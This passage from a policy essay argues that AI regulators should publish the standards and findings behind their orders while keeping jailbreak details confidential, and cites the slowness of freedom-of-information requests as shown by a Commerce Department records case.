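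All of this would be easier to police if regulators published their reasons. Officials can't publish instructions for a jailbreak, but they can publish the standard they applied, the kind of ability they found and what the developer must do to have the order lifted. The company and a judge with security clearance could see the rest. Freedom-of-information requests are too slow to rely on, because they can take years and an AI model would be several generations out of date by then. A law firm asked the US Commerce Department in September 2023 for records about the blacklisting of a Chinese chipmaker, and it took until October 2025 for a judge to find that the department had not justified withholding them (WorldECR, 2025).
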